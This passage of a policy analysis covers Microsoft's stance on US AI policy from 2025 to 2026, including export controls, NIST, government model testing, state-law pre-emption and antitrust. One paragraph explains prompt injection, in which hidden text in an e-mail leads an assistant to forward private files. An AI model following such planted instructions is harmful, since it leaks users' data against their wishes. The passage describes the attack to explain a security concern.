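The policy loosened further when a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January allowed case-by-case review of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications. The new treatment applies to chips below 21,000 TPP that also meet a limit on memory speed, if the applicant satisfies certain conditions. The H100-class chips that the Biden administration had used as the unit for its caps on countries like Poland have a TPP of only about 15,800. BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary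 could face a stricter test than its parent did at home.

### Policy in late 2026

BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after it stopped enforcing the rule. The regulation that rescinded it also introduced new controls, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes in detail. The most important concerns Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres, which they could do without importing any chips. BIS (2026) said it wanted to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

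Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, McQue (2026) connects the regulation with Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore that is suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers.

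BIS also restored the earlier licence requirements for certain groups of countries and added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Smith had listed two of the five, Singapore and Indonesia, among the friends that he said did not belong in Tier Two. Carnegie had predicted in 2025 that controls on one group of countries would push smuggling elsewhere, possibly to Latin America. Brazil's inclusion fits that prediction, although a finding of risk does not prove that smuggling has moved there.

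The new system is better for Microsoft than the one Smith criticised. The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to qualifying buyers with US headquarters, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore generally equip its own data centres in Singapore or Brazil without a licence, while a local competitor needs one. The government has dropped the caps and now relies more on checking who uses the chips, which is close to what Smith wanted.

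The remote-access control could still cause Microsoft some trouble. BIS counts linked data centres together when they share work and data as a single system, so a cloud company may have to add up what it provides to Chinese-owned customers at several sites. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and this counting method as key issues for the industry to raise with BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

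## Standards, safety testing and regulation

In its filing, Microsoft supported more resources for NIST, shared computing for researchers, laws against deepfake fraud, better security for AI applications and wider use of AI in defence. None of these measures would have required much of Microsoft. The larger disputes of early 2025 were about whether the government should test frontier models before release, whether the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that did such testing, would survive, and whether federal law should override state AI laws (pre-emption). It is unclear whether Microsoft took a position on any of these questions, because none appears in the three accounts of the filing.

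### Standards and shared computing

Microsoft considered trust necessary for wide AI adoption, so it wanted NIST to develop better ways of measuring how AI systems perform. Carvão and colleagues quote its statement that "Properly resourcing NIST is vital" to American leadership in this work. A hospital, for example, can compare two diagnostic tools more easily if both suppliers have used the same reliable test. Better measurement would also benefit Microsoft, which sells AI to many such cautious buyers.

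Microsoft and IBM also cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a basis for regulation. The framework is voluntary and divides a company's work into four functions. The company "governs" by setting policies and deciding who is responsible for them, and "maps" by identifying the harm a system could cause in its intended use. It "measures" those risks through testing and "manages" them by adding safeguards and monitoring the system after release.

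Support for NIST is a poor guide to how much regulation a company wants. IFP found that respondents named NIST more often than any other office. It appeared in about 6% of the recommendations that named any part of government, or 8% including the AI Safety Institute. TechNet, a technology lobbying group, wanted new rules to build on NIST's voluntary standards but also wanted a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models, Axios reported. Anthropic also supported NIST and was open to compulsory testing.

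The CREATE AI Act would help university researchers, many of whom cannot afford the chips needed to study large models. The first version, the US Congress' *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, would have established a National AI Research Resource offering computing power, data, educational tools and test facilities. That bill lapsed, and House members introduced the *CREATE AI Act of 2025* to establish the same resource. The National Science Foundation has run a pilot since 2024 that gives researchers and educators computing power and datasets for their experiments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Members of Congress later included the resource in a broader AI bill.

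Microsoft had supported this idea for some time. In its 2023 policy paper *Governing AI*, the company warned that scientific inquiry would suffer unless academics got much more computing power. A permanent programme could also become a customer of cloud companies such as Microsoft. But the research would still be useful, especially if it let outsiders check large companies' claims about their models.

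### Fraud, security and defence

PYMNTS reported that Microsoft supported laws targeting deepfake fraud. The company had already asked Congress for a "deepfake fraud statute" in a 52-page white paper in 2024. The statute would make it illegal to use AI-generated voices and images to defraud people, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Microsoft calls for new laws on AI-generated deepfakes*. Microsoft was particularly concerned about older people and children. In the white paper, it also recommended policies to help people tell whether content is authentic and to detect abusive deepfakes.

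Fraud is already a crime whatever tools the criminal uses, so the new offence would mainly help prosecutors in cases that existing laws cover poorly. It would apply to the person committing the fraud. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that Microsoft wanted to make the developer of the voice or image tool liable.

In the filing, Microsoft asked the government to prioritise cybersecurity for AI applications, but news accounts of it include no specific measures. Microsoft (2023) had described one threat to such applications in a submission to the British government. In this attack, known as prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. For example, an assistant that summarises a user's e-mail could open a message with hidden instructions to forward private files and follow them as if they came from the user. Safeguards in the underlying model may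 not be enough, because the danger depends on what the application lets the assistant do.

Microsoft supported its request on defence by saying that its classified cloud services gave agencies access to advanced AI models "at scale". Amazon made a similar case for its own top-secret cloud. Meyer reported that OpenAI wanted faster security approvals for AI tools, as well as partnerships to build models for classified nuclear work. Google wanted national security agencies to be able to use commercial computing. All four companies were recommending something they could sell. In spring 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks.

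### What the other companies wanted on testing and state laws

OpenAI proposed a narrow, voluntary federal framework that would override state regulation, at a time when state legislatures were considering more than 700 AI bills. Developers that joined would let the government test their models' new capabilities and compare them with foreign models. In return, they would get government contracts and warnings about security threats. According to Insurance Journal, Chris Lehane suggested that the AI Safety Institute could be the main point of contact and that companies submitting models for review could receive "liability protections".

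Meyer noted that most leading developers, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this kind of testing under President Biden. OpenAI was therefore asking for a large new benefit in exchange for something it had mostly agreed to do. The best argument for the bargain is that an exemption from state laws would give a company a strong reason to keep cooperating, whereas it can quietly abandon a voluntary promise. But a developer that did not take part would have no federal duty to submit its models.

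In its submission, quoted by TechTarget, Google asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules". It accepted that federal regulation could cover particular uses of AI, in proportion to their risk, but did not want developers to be responsible when others misused their models. For example, a hospital using an AI system would have duties under health regulations, and the company that trained the underlying model would have fewer. Google supported publishing model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, as long as developers did not have to reveal trade secrets.

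Google also proposed an international norm under which only a company's home government could evaluate its models in depth. This would spare a developer from handing its most sensitive technology to dozens of governments. But a government such as India's would have to rely on American tests of a model used by millions of its citizens, even if it had different concerns.

Anthropic wrote that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". It wanted the AI Safety Institute to sign agreements with developers and build tests with NIST, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. Anthropic also asked for the institute to be preserved, as the consultancy FGS Global (2025) noted. The institute's survival was a concern in March 2025 because the administration's mass firings had hit both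 it and NIST hard.

The proposals would have different results if, for example, a developer suspected its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under Anthropic's approach, the law could require the developer to test for this. Under OpenAI's, the government would examine the model if the developer had joined the framework. Google wanted its national framework to protect national security, so it might include some testing, but it is unclear from the published descriptions what a developer would have to do before release.

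Carvão and colleagues write that large technology companies called for pre-emption, but the only large companies they name or quote on this point are Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their general statement therefore does not establish Microsoft's position.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a group that includes Microsoft, asked for voluntary programmes in which government experts could evaluate models before and after release. It argued that officials have knowledge and intelligence about chemical, biological and nuclear threats that companies cannot get elsewhere. It also asked for more testing capacity, including facilities at Sandia National Laboratories, and for closer work with Britain's AI Security Institute. These requests were the Forum's and not necessarily Microsoft's.

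### Microsoft's earlier support for licences

In 2023 Microsoft wanted much stricter regulation than any of these proposals. *Governing AI* endorsed a call by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to require licences for developers of the most capable models, and Microsoft supported a new regulator to issue them. Developers would have to notify the regulator before large training runs, assess their models for dangerous capabilities, have internal and external experts test them extensively before release, and monitor them afterwards.

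Data centres that tested or ran such models would also need licences, giving the regulator a second way to enforce the rules. Operators might have to report when a customer used enough computing power to suggest it was training a frontier model. Microsoft would have had to comply with many of these requirements, although a large company could afford them more easily than a new competitor.

The regulator would first have to decide which models needed a licence. Microsoft suggested starting with a threshold for the computing power used in training, which is fairly easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model can do. It wanted to switch to a threshold based on dangerous capabilities as soon as possible. In October 2023 the company told the British government that it supported a globally coordinated licensing regime. It also described a joint safety board with OpenAI that had reviewed several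 frontier models, including GPT-4, before release.

A capability threshold needs reliable tests, and Microsoft (2024) told NIST in February of that year that researchers did not yet have them. There was no widely accepted way to show that a test measured what it was supposed to. A model could score well because the test questions had been in its training data. Most tests also examined models alone, though people use them as part of larger systems. Microsoft gave the example of two systems, one that summarises sales data and one that summarises e-mails, which may have similar weaknesses even though no single test input would make sense for both.

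Microsoft recommended more detailed guidance on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. It also wanted NIST to identify the largest gaps in testing and decide which of them it should fill itself. Microsoft was keen to support this work through the AI Safety Institute's consortium, but warned that people should rely on test results only as far as the methods justified. Unreliable tests are a serious problem for licensing, because they could lead a regulator to refuse a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

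The 2025 request for a well-funded NIST follows from this advice. Microsoft's support for academic computing and its interest in existing laws for particular sectors also go back to 2023. Microsoft's position changed most clearly on how to regulate frontier models. In 2023 it wrote that society should not leave these issues to companies' "good judgment and self-restraint alone", whereas Carvão and colleagues describe its 2025 position as support for voluntary frameworks.

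None of the accounts of the filing mentions licences. Microsoft had not necessarily come to oppose them, since OSTP had asked how to avoid unnecessary burdens on developers and a request for a new regulator had little chance of success. But licensing was no longer prominent in what the company told the government.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. CAISI continued to test frontier models, so Anthropic's request to preserve the institute largely succeeded.

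The AI Action Plan added to CAISI's work, recommending that it study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them where appropriate, according to the text archived by AGORA. Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits, noted that CAISI would also bring federal agencies and researchers together to share good practice in building evaluations. The administration promised to work with companies to check their models for national security risks. This is close to what the Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic had requested, but companies would have no legal duty to submit a model.

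The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. This was a political change to a document that Microsoft had cited as a basis for regulation. In its 2024 advice to NIST, Microsoft had described checking whether its systems work better for some people than for others. The framework is voluntary, so Microsoft could continue these checks after the revision, but other companies might feel less pressure to do the same. The plan could not settle NIST's funding, because Congress controls the budget.

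On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI before release. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) linked the agreements to officials' alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often remove some safeguards from the versions they provide, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

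Microsoft and government scientists will look for unexpected behaviour and develop shared datasets and testing procedures. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that these should make assessments more systematic and easier to repeat, addressing one of the gaps Microsoft described to NIST in 2024. Natasha Crampton, who signed that advice as Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that testing for national security risks "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments". Microsoft also signed an agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute, which will study safeguards and how conversational AI affects users in sensitive situations.

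The agreement is good evidence that Microsoft supported government testing by 2026, but not of what the company wrote in its submission fourteen months earlier. The agreement is also weaker than Microsoft's 2023 proposal for a licensing regulator, which could have delayed or blocked a release. Neither report describes CAISI as having that power.

Executive Order 14409 also directs federal agencies to benchmark AI models. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, suggests that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE, could do the testing. These centres do not depend on money from the developers they would assess, so they have less reason to be lenient.

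### State laws in late 2026

The companies that wanted pre-emption had made less progress. The AI Action Plan seemed to suggest that the Federal Communications Commission could override some state AI rules under the Communications Act of 1934. Bullock, in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, thought this was unlikely to work for any broad set of laws, because the relevant provision concerns telecommunications services. The commission would also probably have to invite public comments first, and states could challenge its decision in court.

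Trump tried again to pre-empt state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against pre-emption, called the order "fairly weak" without action by Congress. Its legal point is sound, because a president can direct federal agencies and put pressure on states but cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The White House then asked Congress to enact a moratorium on state AI laws.

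In late 2026 broad pre-emption of state AI laws still depended on Congress, and California, New York and Illinois had developed their own measures for frontier AI. OpenAI had warned in March 2025 that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. In a later proposal for a federal framework, it called the three states' measures "harmonized approaches" and counted them among the foundations for national rules. The argument that companies cannot comply with every state's laws weakens as those laws become more alike.

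### Competition

The plan's most direct potential benefit for Microsoft was its recommendation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) review Biden-era investigations. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) reported that the review also covered final orders, consent decrees and injunctions. The FTC could therefore try to relax restrictions it had imposed on companies, as well as drop current cases.

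On 12 March 2025, three days before OSTP's deadline, Bloomberg reported that the FTC under Trump was going ahead with the Microsoft investigation begun under the previous administration. That month Trump fired the commission's two Democratic members, who sued to block their dismissals. With only Republicans left, the FTC was probably more likely to follow the White House's recommendation.

Some smaller AI developers had asked for the opposite. Mistral, a French company with an office in California, wanted the FTC and the Justice Department to enforce antitrust law so that start-ups could compete with established companies. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wanted Congress to update the law for the same reason. Their concern is especially relevant to Microsoft, which sells computing power to AI developers and also competes with them. If Microsoft gave its own products or partners better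 terms, a smaller developer might have few other suppliers to choose from.
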